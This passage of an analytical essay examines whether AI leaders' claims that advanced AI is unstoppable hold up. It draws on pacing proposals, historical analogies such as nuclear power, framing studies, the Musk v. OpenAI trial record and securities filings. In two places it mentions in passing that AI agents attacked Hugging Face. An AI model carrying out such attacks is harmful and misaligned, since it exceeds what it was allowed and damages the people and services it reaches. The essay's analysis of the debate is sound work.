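Whether the proposed rules would protect Anthropic depends on which companies they bind. If Anthropic alone waits 75 days and its nearest competitor is 90 days behind, it could lose most of its lead. If the law makes both companies wait 75 days at the same level of capability, both reach the next level later and the 90-day gap remains. Amodei makes the same point when he writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The version he recommends to governments is therefore much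 better for a leader than the one he declined to adopt alone. That doesn't make it a bad rule, because a leader would have strong reason to resist a rule that took away its lead.

A leading company that slows down also risks having others copy its models in the meantime. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic called in the summer for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Such a crackdown, together with the waiting period, would make it harder for followers to catch up. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This spares small start-ups, but a growing competitor would become subject to the rules just as it became a threat.

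Other parts of the proposal would burden Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that compliance with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask Congress to block stricter state laws and reduce its liability.

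Amodei also argues that Anthropic's success is good for everyone's safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy its practices to keep up. He writes that this works better if the company is the leader, and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws other companies into both races. This argument is convenient for Anthropic because it turns a commercial aim into a safety measure. But Amodei says in a note that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of the benefit.

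### What one company's pause can show

The pauses of 2026 disprove the claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and Anthropic postponed a new model by at least six weeks, and both are still among the leaders. But the claim in the January essay was that others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and a pause by one company can't refute that.

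If a company slows down alone, it delays the frontier by no more than its lead. Say Anthropic would reach a given level of capability on 1 June and OpenAI on 1 July. If Anthropic takes six months longer, OpenAI still gets there on 1 July, so the delay is only 30 days. If both companies take six months longer, the delay is the full six months, provided that nobody else gets there first.

The people who fear AI most disagree about whether a lab should stop on its own. Häggström is among those who want the labs to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. If Anthropic stopped, it would remove the danger from its own future models but directly delay the frontier by a few months at most. The larger effect would have to come from the alarm it raised. If one of the most successful AI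 companies gave up its business out of fear, governments might take the danger far more seriously than they would after another essay. No frontier lab has tried this, and governments might instead decide that the company had lost its nerve.

Anthropic's smaller steps have already had some influence. On the day Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI did too, as the Race to the Top predicts. But admitting evaluators takes a company very little time. A harder test would be whether OpenAI, Google and Meta adopt a waiting period that delays their research, and whether any of them lengthens it before a law requires them to. Even that would show only that American companies can slow down together. China's leading labs have no evaluators under Amodei's plan, and he has not yet explained what would persuade Beijing to let them in.

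## Metaphors, historical comparisons and grammar

People who talk about pacing AI, or about its missing brake pedal, are comparing it to a vehicle that someone could drive more slowly. The brakeless train in the Cato Unbound essay implies instead that no one can slow AI down. Neither image is evidence about AI, but a listener who accepts one has already partly decided whether anyone can stop it. *AI is Like…*, a literature review, points out that people can use analogies for AI without meaning to, and that such framings can affect policy and law.

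Grammar can also make advanced AI seem inevitable. "We are ready for the arrival of superintelligence" and "We are not ready for the arrival of superintelligence" contradict each other, but both assume that superintelligence will arrive. Linguists call this a presupposition, an assumption that remains when the sentence is negated. To dispute it, a listener has to change the subject from readiness to whether superintelligence will arrive at all. Zuckerberg's question about who will have access to superintelligence makes the same assumption. The subject of a sentence matters too. "AI is advancing" leaves out the people who are paying for the work and could stop, whereas "A few companies are paying to advance AI" includes them.

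### Waves, genies, fire and the bomb

Suleyman called his September 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. The metaphor fits how AI reaches most people, which is quickly, from far away and without their consent. But unlike AI, a wave doesn't need investors, electricity or customers, and no court can order it to stop. The metaphor also suggests that people should protect themselves or move out of the way. That is good advice for a small business or a small country with no say over what the frontier labs do, but not for the head of a lab, who is helping to make the wave. Suleyman didn't conclude that people were powerless. In January 2024 he published an article called "Containment for AI", and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) quotes his call for legal and political as well as technical means of "maintaining societal control of AI".

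Genies and departed trains stand for events that nobody can undo, although in the *Arabian Nights* the fisherman tricks the genie back into the jar. William Dally of Nvidia told senators in 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", in one of the hearings that Leach studied. This is accurate for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but not for one that a company keeps on its own servers and can withdraw, or one that nobody has trained yet. Someone who pictures a single genie will give up on prevention and try to live with the result, even though companies still choose whether to release each new model.

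In October 2023, Andreessen wrote that the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", a line that Pérez-Urbina also quotes. AI resembles fire, electricity and the printing press in having many uses, and people adopted all three almost everywhere. But these examples were chosen because they succeeded. People in 1970 also expected supersonic airliners to become common, and they did not. Fire also needs little more than dry wood, so no tribe could have kept it from the others for long, whereas a frontier model needs an enormous data centre.

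Comparisons with great inventions usually suggest that people should adapt and worry less. In "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that nobody looks back wishing they were a lamplighter. That is probably true, but someone losing a job now still has to pay the rent until the better one appears. People adapted to fire and electricity, but they also set up fire brigades and wrote building codes and wiring rules, so these comparisons support regulating AI at least as well as leaving it alone.

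Technology leaders have cited the atomic bomb both as a warning and as a model. In August 2014, Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in a 2015 email to him, Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The bomb resembles frontier AI in that few groups could afford it, it needed scarce materials, and its builders feared that someone worse would get there first. Scientists urged the United States to start because they feared a German bomb. Germany never came close, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so the argument that a rival would build one anyway proved correct for the Soviet Union, though not for Germany.

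The main difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that the bomb had a single purpose and a single customer, while companies sell AI to anyone who will pay. Everyone could also see what the bomb did, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Someone who accepts the comparison might want a secret government project or an international inspectorate, and Altman has proposed versions of both.

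### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test of inevitability than the bomb, because companies sold it to ordinary customers and experts expected it to spread. According to Hoque in Fast Company Middle East, the Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,000 or more American reactors for 2000, but only 96 were running in March 2026. Hoque also notes that AI leaders often mention nuclear power with regret. Andreessen called the end of its large-scale deployment "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" of his lifetime. Amodei puts it first among technologies that "work well in a technical sense" but that regulation or misplaced fear held back.

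The Commission's forecast of a thousand reactors by 2000 was reasonable at the time. In 1962 the Commission had projected 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. Then, in the first nine and a half months of 1967, electric utilities planned 30 new plants with a total of about 25,000 megawatts, according to Resources' *atomic power plants*, and the Commission kept raising its long-range projections. If utilities had kept planning about 38 plants a year, each with one reactor, they would have planned the thousandth reactor by about 1993, with several years left to build it before 2000. A forecaster who extrapolates today's orders for AI data centres reasons in much the same way.

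Andreessen and Hoque both attribute the shortfall mainly to people's objections, though Andreessen deplores them and Hoque doesn't. The 900 missing reactors are partly the result of that restraint, but also of weak demand. Forecasters in the early 1970s greatly overestimated how much energy the country would use in 2000, because they didn't foresee the oil price shocks or the efficiency measures that followed. Engineers still knew how to build reactors, but the future that experts had predicted from a steep trend and a full order book didn't happen.

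Whatever held back nuclear power might also hold back AI. This is a difficulty for Andreessen's manifesto, and for anyone else who regrets what happened to nuclear power but thinks nobody can hold AI back. Whether AI should be held back is a separate question. Andreessen may well be right that the world would be better off with more reactors.

Someone who believes in strong inevitability can reply that AI differs from nuclear technology, and in some ways it does. A reactor takes years to build, is hard for inspectors to miss, and costs about as much to build a second time. A trained model is a set of files that people can copy in hours and hide on ordinary disks. But the data centre that trains a frontier model is much more like a reactor, since it needs a site, permits and a huge supply of power. So the nuclear record is fairly good evidence that governments could limit the largest training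 runs, but poor evidence that they could recall a published model.

Countries also lost little by abstaining from nuclear power, because electricity from a coal plant runs the same factories. France gets most of its electricity from reactors and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, but France has not gained a large advantage over Germany as a result. If advanced AI gives its owners an overwhelming advantage, as Barnett and colleagues argue, a country that does without it will lose far more. The American shortfall also didn't stop other countries from building reactors, so it doesn't show that the whole world would hold back.

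### Two close readings

Nuclear power is also one of the original examples of a sociotechnical imaginary, a concept from the scholars Jasanoff and Kim. A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared picture of a good future made possible by technology, which institutions support and leaders keep presenting in public. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted one such picture. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live and, often, of who should be in charge.

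Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which has about 1,000 words, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which has about 10,000. Both appeared in the autumn of 2024. Barkett read each closely, asking what its wording includes and leaves out, then compared them and found four moves in both:

1. The author distances himself from AI hype, then makes enormous promises.
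2. He presents AGI as the next stage of human history.
3. He admits that there are risks but doesn't let them change the forecast.
4. He describes a future that depends on companies like his, while hardly mentioning his own.

Much of Barkett's evidence for the second move is grammatical. Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", which implies a destination that exists whether or not anyone goes there. He reduces decades of research and investment to "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people involved. He says that the ability to make such systems may be "the most consequential fact" in history, though he could have called it a decision.

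These observations about Altman's sentences are sharp, but they don't settle what he was claiming. Barkett calls "deep learning worked" passive, but it is active, and a doctor who says "the vaccine worked" isn't denying that somebody made it. Altman also says the path is paved partly with "human will". The evidence about Amodei is weaker still. The passage that Barkett treats as Amodei's most direct statement of inevitability is about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei says humanity was already heading toward them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed this up.

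Barkett concludes that Altman and Amodei write this way because of their companies' position and not just their personalities. Two essays can't establish this, especially since Amodei published a few weeks after Altman and may have been influenced by his essay. Barkett concedes that imitation could explain part of the similarity and that there is no comparable company to serve as a contrast.

Pérez-Urbina used more texts and a more systematic method. From 19 executives and investors with power over AI, Pérez-Urbina chose the seven who had written most substantially about its effects on society and analysed two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina looked for a "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. This involved labelling sentences for or against the doctrine, counting the labels per 1,000 words, giving the more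 important ones double weight and subtracting one total from the other. For example, in a text of 2,000 words, six sentences with a double-weight label in favour and four with a single-weight one add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points in favour.

Ten of the 14 texts combine a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable engine of progress. This category groups "essential", "primary" and "inevitable" together, so the count doesn't show how many texts call AI inevitable. Thirteen texts acknowledge risks, and all of them justify or manage the risk in a way that favours technology. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledges no risks.

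Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. This is weak evidence of a trend, because five or more would score higher about 23 per cent of the time if each author were equally likely to move up or down. The scores also depend on one researcher's judgement about labels and weights. The study leaves out speeches and short posts, so it does not cover Musk.

The two studies disagree about Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Barkett finds that it presents AGI as historically inevitable, just as Altman's essay does. Pérez-Urbina puts Altman's essay among the most one-sided but classes Amodei's as "benign" techno-optimism, partly because texts of that kind contradict the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Two careful readings differ so much about what the essay asserts that neither is a safe guide to what Amodei intended. Both researchers acknowledge that close reading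 can't measure a text's effect on its audience. Counting words, such as "will" in Zuckerberg's essay, can't measure it either.

### Does the wording change minds?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling AI inevitable changes support for regulating it. The closest one tested something like the opposite message, that humans make AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to read a short text or nothing. Two of the 14 texts in the last survey explained that people choose the data, design the system and interpret its results. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4 per cent lower among people who read one of these texts, and 6.2 per cent lower among those who read the other, than among people who read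 nothing. One of these differences seems to have met only the institute's looser standard of statistical significance.

These readers had just seen the answer to the question, so a small shift is unsurprising. The researchers also asked about support for policies, but their published graphs don't include those results. Someone can also know that people build AI and still think nobody can stop them.

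FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) goes further than this experiment and recommends distinguishing AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The support for this advice comes mainly from interviews and focus groups. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that participants who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. That reassurance may be misplaced, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be conscious to do it.

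Wording can affect support for regulation on a related subject, AI's environmental impact. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about this impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different risks on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk the least.

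One poll gives some reason to doubt that expecting advanced AI makes people give up on regulating it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 75 per cent expected developers to build AI as capable as skilled human experts. In the same poll, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 48 per cent must have held both views. People who knew most about current AI were more likely than others both to expect expert-level AI and to want strong regulation. But the poll didn't measure whether people thought anyone could prevent such AI, so it doesn't directly test belief in inevitability.

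An experiment could easily test whether calling superintelligence inevitable changes support for regulation. Researchers could give all participants the same description of superintelligence and the same forecast, then tell half that governments could still prevent it and the other half that nobody can. With 1,000 people in each group and support for regulation near 70 per cent, they could measure the difference to within about four percentage points. They would need to ask separately about bans and about ways of adapting, such as safety tests or help for people who lose their jobs, because the claim of inevitability might lower support for bans and raise support for adapting.

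## Do the executives believe what they say?

Barkett and Pérez-Urbina disagreed about whether Amodei's essay presented AGI as inevitable, and they could not have learned by reading it more closely whether he believed it. An executive who says that nobody can stop AI may believe it after weighing the evidence, and would say the same with no money at stake. The claim may instead be messaging, chosen for its effect on investors, legislators or staff, whether or not the executive thinks it is true. Or the executive may honestly believe the claim but have accepted it on weaker evidence than usual because it suited their interests. These explanations can overlap, since someone can believe that AI is coming and exaggerate how soon.

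Public statements rarely show whether an executive sincerely believes that AI is unstoppable, holds a belief shaped by self-interest, or is only messaging, because an executive could write the same essay in all three cases. Suppose an observer thinks the three equally likely, and that in each case the executive has a 90 per cent chance of calling AI unstoppable in public. Hearing the claim then leaves each probability at one third. An action that requires the executive to give something up is more informative. Suppose the chance of taking it is 50 per cent for a sincere believer, 30 per cent for someone whose interest shaped the belief, and 10 per cent for someone who is only messaging. If the executive takes it, the probability of sincere belief rises to 50/90, or 56 per cent, and that of pure messaging falls to 11 per cent.

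Four tests look for evidence of this more informative kind:

1. Do the speaker's private records match the public statements?
2. Did the belief come before the interest?
3. Does the speaker accept costs because of the belief?
4. Does the claim stay the same when the audience changes?

### The record of Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public much of what its founders had written in private. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and later accused Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, of shifting it toward making money without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

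Musk's lawyers emphasized Brockman's private journal, in which he wrote in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He told the court that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). According to *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026), he wrote the line days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep it one (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026).

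The journal is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about money while the founders were deciding what kind of organisation OpenAI should be. It provides almost no evidence about whether he thought AGI was coming. Someone who hoped to earn a billion dollars from OpenAI probably did believe in AGI.

The founders' letters also differ from their public statements more on the organisation than on AI. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI had promised to encourage its researchers to publish, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered, "Yup," in an exchange that OpenAI later published in its own account of the dispute. Sutskever and Brockman's admission in 2017 that money had influenced them also suggests a gap between what the founders said about the organisation in private and in public. But the letters match what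 the founders said publicly about whether somebody would build AGI. In his 2015 email, Altman called AI almost certainly unstoppable, and in December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" if it was to matter next to Google.

Private letters can also be written to persuade. Altman wrote his email to a billionaire whose support he wanted, so he had a reason to make the project sound urgent. Brockman had no reader to persuade in his journal, which makes it better evidence of what he thought, but Musk's lawyers chose which lines the jury heard.

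At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," he replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Such complaints are a reason to trust his unsupported word less, but they don't show that he doubts his own forecasts. Musk had an interest too, and OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of xAI.

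On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Fortune, 2026). The Free Press Journal reports that the law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that Musk will appeal. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether the founders had broken a promise, so the verdict adds nothing to what the documents show about their honesty.

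### Which came first, the belief or the interest?

The order matters because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to demand less evidence for a welcome conclusion than for an unwelcome one. In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a motorcycle accident and had one play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Plaintiffs predicted a larger award from the judge than defendants did, even though both could earn a bonus for an accurate prediction. When people learned their roles before they read the file, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to agree on a settlement, compared with 6 per cent when they read the file first. Knowing which side they were on had changed how they read the evidence.

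Altman and Musk had formed views about AI before they had AI companies, so the companies can't have caused those early views, though they may help to sustain them. Musk had already started competing when he became much surer that he couldn't stop AI. Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so his concern about safety also predates his company. But he was already running a leading lab when he called a substantial slowdown untenable.

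Zuckerberg's views changed as Meta's interests did. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered, "more hysterical". By 2025 he was writing that superintelligence was in sight, while Meta offered researchers enormous sums to help build it. AI had improved greatly in those nine years. That gave him good reasons to change his mind, but the timing doesn't establish whether they were decisive. Andreessen has invested in technology and Huang has sold chips for so long that neither has a useful record of views from before he had a financial interest.

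A match between belief and interest also has an innocent explanation, because people put their money and careers into what they already believe in.

A wish for reassurance can also shape this belief. The replacement argument can comfort people who build AI while thinking it dangerous, even if they have nothing to gain financially, because it implies that their own work hardly adds to the danger.

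### What the beliefs have cost

A sacrifice is evidence that an executive holds a belief only if the belief gives them a reason to make it. Someone who thinks that nobody can stop AI has no reason to stop building it, and building it is profitable, so continuing to build it is poor evidence of what an executive believes. The belief that AI is dangerous calls for more sacrifice because it gives a company reasons to turn down business. Most of the sacrifices AI leaders have made concern that belief.

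Anthropic refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. This is strong evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose sales over a principle, but the principle concerns what governments may do with AI and has little to do with whether anyone can stop its development.

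Anthropic has also dropped a safety pledge that could have become very expensive to keep. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, it pledged to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. The pledge cost little while the models were weak. In February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", a set of goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

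Anthropic's training delay in November probably cost it a substantial sum, but one it could afford. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion for six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 20 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, compared with the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand. Anthropic also announced the delay after it had sold its shares, so the news could not lower the offer price.

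Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence is safest when everyone has it. Publishing Meta's best models would test whether he believes this, because it would require a sacrifice from the company, but he has promised to release only some models openly. Altman has asked for legal limits on how intelligent AI may become. OpenAI could lose a great deal if a government agreed, though it has lost much less from his support so far.

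Nvidia has made commitments to its suppliers that would lose it a lot of money if demand for AI collapsed, so its leaders very probably do expect demand to grow. But they could expect that without believing that every firm and country has to buy.

Executives' spending can also suggest that they doubt AI is inevitable. Brockman has given money to a political committee that opposes separate state AI laws. Like Andreessen's lobbying, this makes less sense if laws can't affect AI's course, though Brockman might only want to protect OpenAI's profits.

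### Essays and securities filings

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. If the statement misstates or omits something important, investors can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore include every plausible warning, because companies don't get sued for being too cautious. Essays tend to be too bold instead. Both can be honest, so comparing an essay with a filing is useful mainly where each makes a specific claim about AI.

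In July 2026 Musk called AI's progress "inexorable". But in its *S-1/A*, the amended filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX told investors that it expected to invest heavily for years before its AI products and other initiatives "become profitable, which may never occur". Its AI division had made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. The company also said that a "material slowdown in the growth of AI applications" could reduce the need for its data centres in orbit, and that governments might impose "restrictions or prohibitions" on the use of AI if people saw it as too disruptive.

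Most of these warnings are compatible with what Musk says in public, because AI's advance could be inevitable even if SpaceX lost money on it. The warning about prohibitions fits less well, since it concerns AI in general. But a company has to disclose risks that are merely possible, and even a ban on some uses in a few countries would justify the warning.

Musk has told the public that people must merge with machines. But SpaceX also counted "human augmentation" among emerging markets that "may not develop as we expect, or at all", though it said it believed they would develop over time. If people must merge with machines, it is odd to warn that the market for it might never develop.

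SpaceX promoted its grander vision in the same prospectus, estimating its potential market at $28.5 trillion, with AI accounting for 93 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). It also warned that its market estimates might be wrong. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), which described an earlier version of the prospectus, found the risk section "far more cautious" than Musk's public statements. That contrast is real, but part of it exists within the prospectus, which contains both the warnings and the grander vision.

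In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The risks fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's listing.

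Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing the danger down "quite a lot". Both have a point. The filing is candid compared with ordinary prospectuses, which never mention the end of humanity, but less so compared with what Amodei has said, which is that the probability of AI destroying humanity is 10 to 25 per cent. The filing's phrase "could pose" would be equally true of a risk of one in a million, so someone who had read only that would not guess that his estimate was so high.

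Amodei and his company have also presented recursive self-improvement to the public mostly as a danger and to investors mostly as a necessity. In September, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. In October, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented the same process as its core business plan and said it would lose to its rivals without it. These statements are consistent if Anthropic is caught in a race it would like to slow.

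The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* finds a similar contrast in June, when Anthropic submitted a draft of its filing and three days later argued for keeping "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The essay goes too far when it says the filing prices in "the assumption that the machine never stops". Investors can value a company highly while allowing for some chance of a pause, and Anthropic was asking only for the option to pause.

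Anthropic was much less certain about adoption than about AI's abilities. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, but its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. It told investors that it could end up paying for idle equipment if it overestimated demand. According to Gizmodo, CNBC reported before the filing appeared that Anthropic would also name public hostility to AI as a key risk.

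OpenAI submitted its own S-1 in June without making it public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so outsiders could not compare that draft with Altman's essays. Altman conceded to CNBC that concern about costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). The Axios article also describes a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent.

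Huang made his claim that "everybody has to build infrastructure" on a call with analysts, where false statements can lead to lawsuits. That legal risk adds little to the claim's credibility, because the claim is too vague for a court to test.

### Is talk of danger a form of marketing?

Some critics think executives talk about extinction to advertise their products. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, and rules prompted by fear may keep smaller competitors out. In late 2024 Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, tested this charge by collecting technology executives' statements about the risk. Lovely reasoned that if such talk served the industry, the heads of its largest companies should be among those warning most. Most of them played down the danger. Musk was the only current head of a giant technology company who explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's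 existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

Lovely also cites California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to impose binding safety rules on powerful models, which Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed. Their opposition is hard to explain if they were spreading fear in order to be regulated.

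The best reply is that giants like Google and Amazon are the wrong companies to examine, because they already had customers, whom talk of extinction could only frighten. A new lab needed researchers and patient investors, and OpenAI attracted both partly by promising to be the safe alternative. As OpenAI grew, Altman became more reassuring, and in 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". The State of AI, a website about the industry, similarly argues that talk of extinction was an easy way for a lab to stand out until securities law applied to it. Lovely partly agrees and suspects that OpenAI has gained more from the hype than any other company, but guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015.

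The charge that warnings about AI are marketing fits OpenAI's early years better than it fits Anthropic in 2026. The State of AI expected Anthropic's lawyers to replace talk of extinction with milder terms, but the company kept the word "existential" where it could put off buyers and invite lawsuits. Even in OpenAI's case, a warning that attracted good researchers may have done so because the founders meant it.

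Evidence from staff is harder to dismiss as advertising. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, while the company was preparing to go public, and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported the warning and put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. *The State of AI* points out that this constrained the lawyers, because a prospectus that ignored the danger would have contradicted one of the company's senior researchers.

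Hubinger and Coxon are good evidence that people inside the labs really are afraid, but weaker evidence about the executives, because a cynical chief executive could also hire sincere researchers. Lovely's review includes more direct testimony from an employee of a leading lab, who had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and usually found the concern genuine. This is one anonymous person, who may have been loyal to friends. If the employee is right, Coxon's accusation becomes more serious, because leaders who believe in the danger would be going ahead anyway.

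### Who becomes an AI executive

Even if all AI executives agree that nobody can stop AI, they could all be honest and reasoning well. People who think AI is dangerous and can be stopped rarely start AI companies, because they would rather do something else, such as try to stop it.

Suppose 1,000 people have the skill and contacts to found a frontier lab, and 200 of them think AI is unstoppable. If 5 per cent of those 200 found a lab, and only 0.5 per cent of the other 800 do, there would be ten founders from the first group and four from the second. Ten of the 14 founders, or 71 per cent, would think AI is unstoppable, compared with 20 per cent of the 1,000 people who could have founded a lab.

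The selection continues after a company is running. Investors prefer founders who are sure the technology will arrive, and employees who come to think their work is indefensible tend to leave, as Coxon did. Selection alone could therefore produce agreement among the remaining leaders, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right or that they coordinated their message. Selection also affects their opponents, because people who think AI can be stopped are more likely to join campaigns to stop it.

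### How far the evidence goes for each speaker

Altman has probably believed for a long time that someone will build advanced AI, since he told Musk so before OpenAI existed. How much he fears it is harder to judge. He stressed the danger when he was starting OpenAI, said less about it as the company grew, and returned to it in 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's needs could explain why he stressed the danger at first and later said less about it, but they don't explain well why he returned to it.

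There is good evidence that Musk feared AI before he had much to gain from it. There is less evidence that he believes he can't stop it, and that belief became firm once he was competing, when it was convenient. He may well hold it sincerely, but no decision that required a sacrifice from him depends on it.

The evidence of sincere worry is strongest for Amodei, because Anthropic has given up government business and delayed a model. But that evidence is incomplete, since the company also dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei also changed his mind within eight months about whether AI can be slowed. He would have had less reason to do that if he were only repeating a useful message, but the change also suggests he was too confident in January.

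Zuckerberg's statements have suited Meta's interests both when he dismissed the danger and when he declared superintelligence close. No private record or major sacrifice has come to light that would show whether he believes them or makes them because they help Meta. Meta's spending shows that he expects AI to be valuable, a much weaker belief than the one in his essay.

Andreessen has argued for technology and invested in it for decades, so his enthusiasm is very probably genuine. His political spending and much of his manifesto suggest that he thinks governments can hold technology back.

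Nvidia's enormous commitments to its suppliers suggest that Huang believes what he says about demand. The evidence doesn't show whether he believes each country needs to own its AI. He advises companies to rent intelligence, which suggests he doesn't think every customer has to own the hardware.
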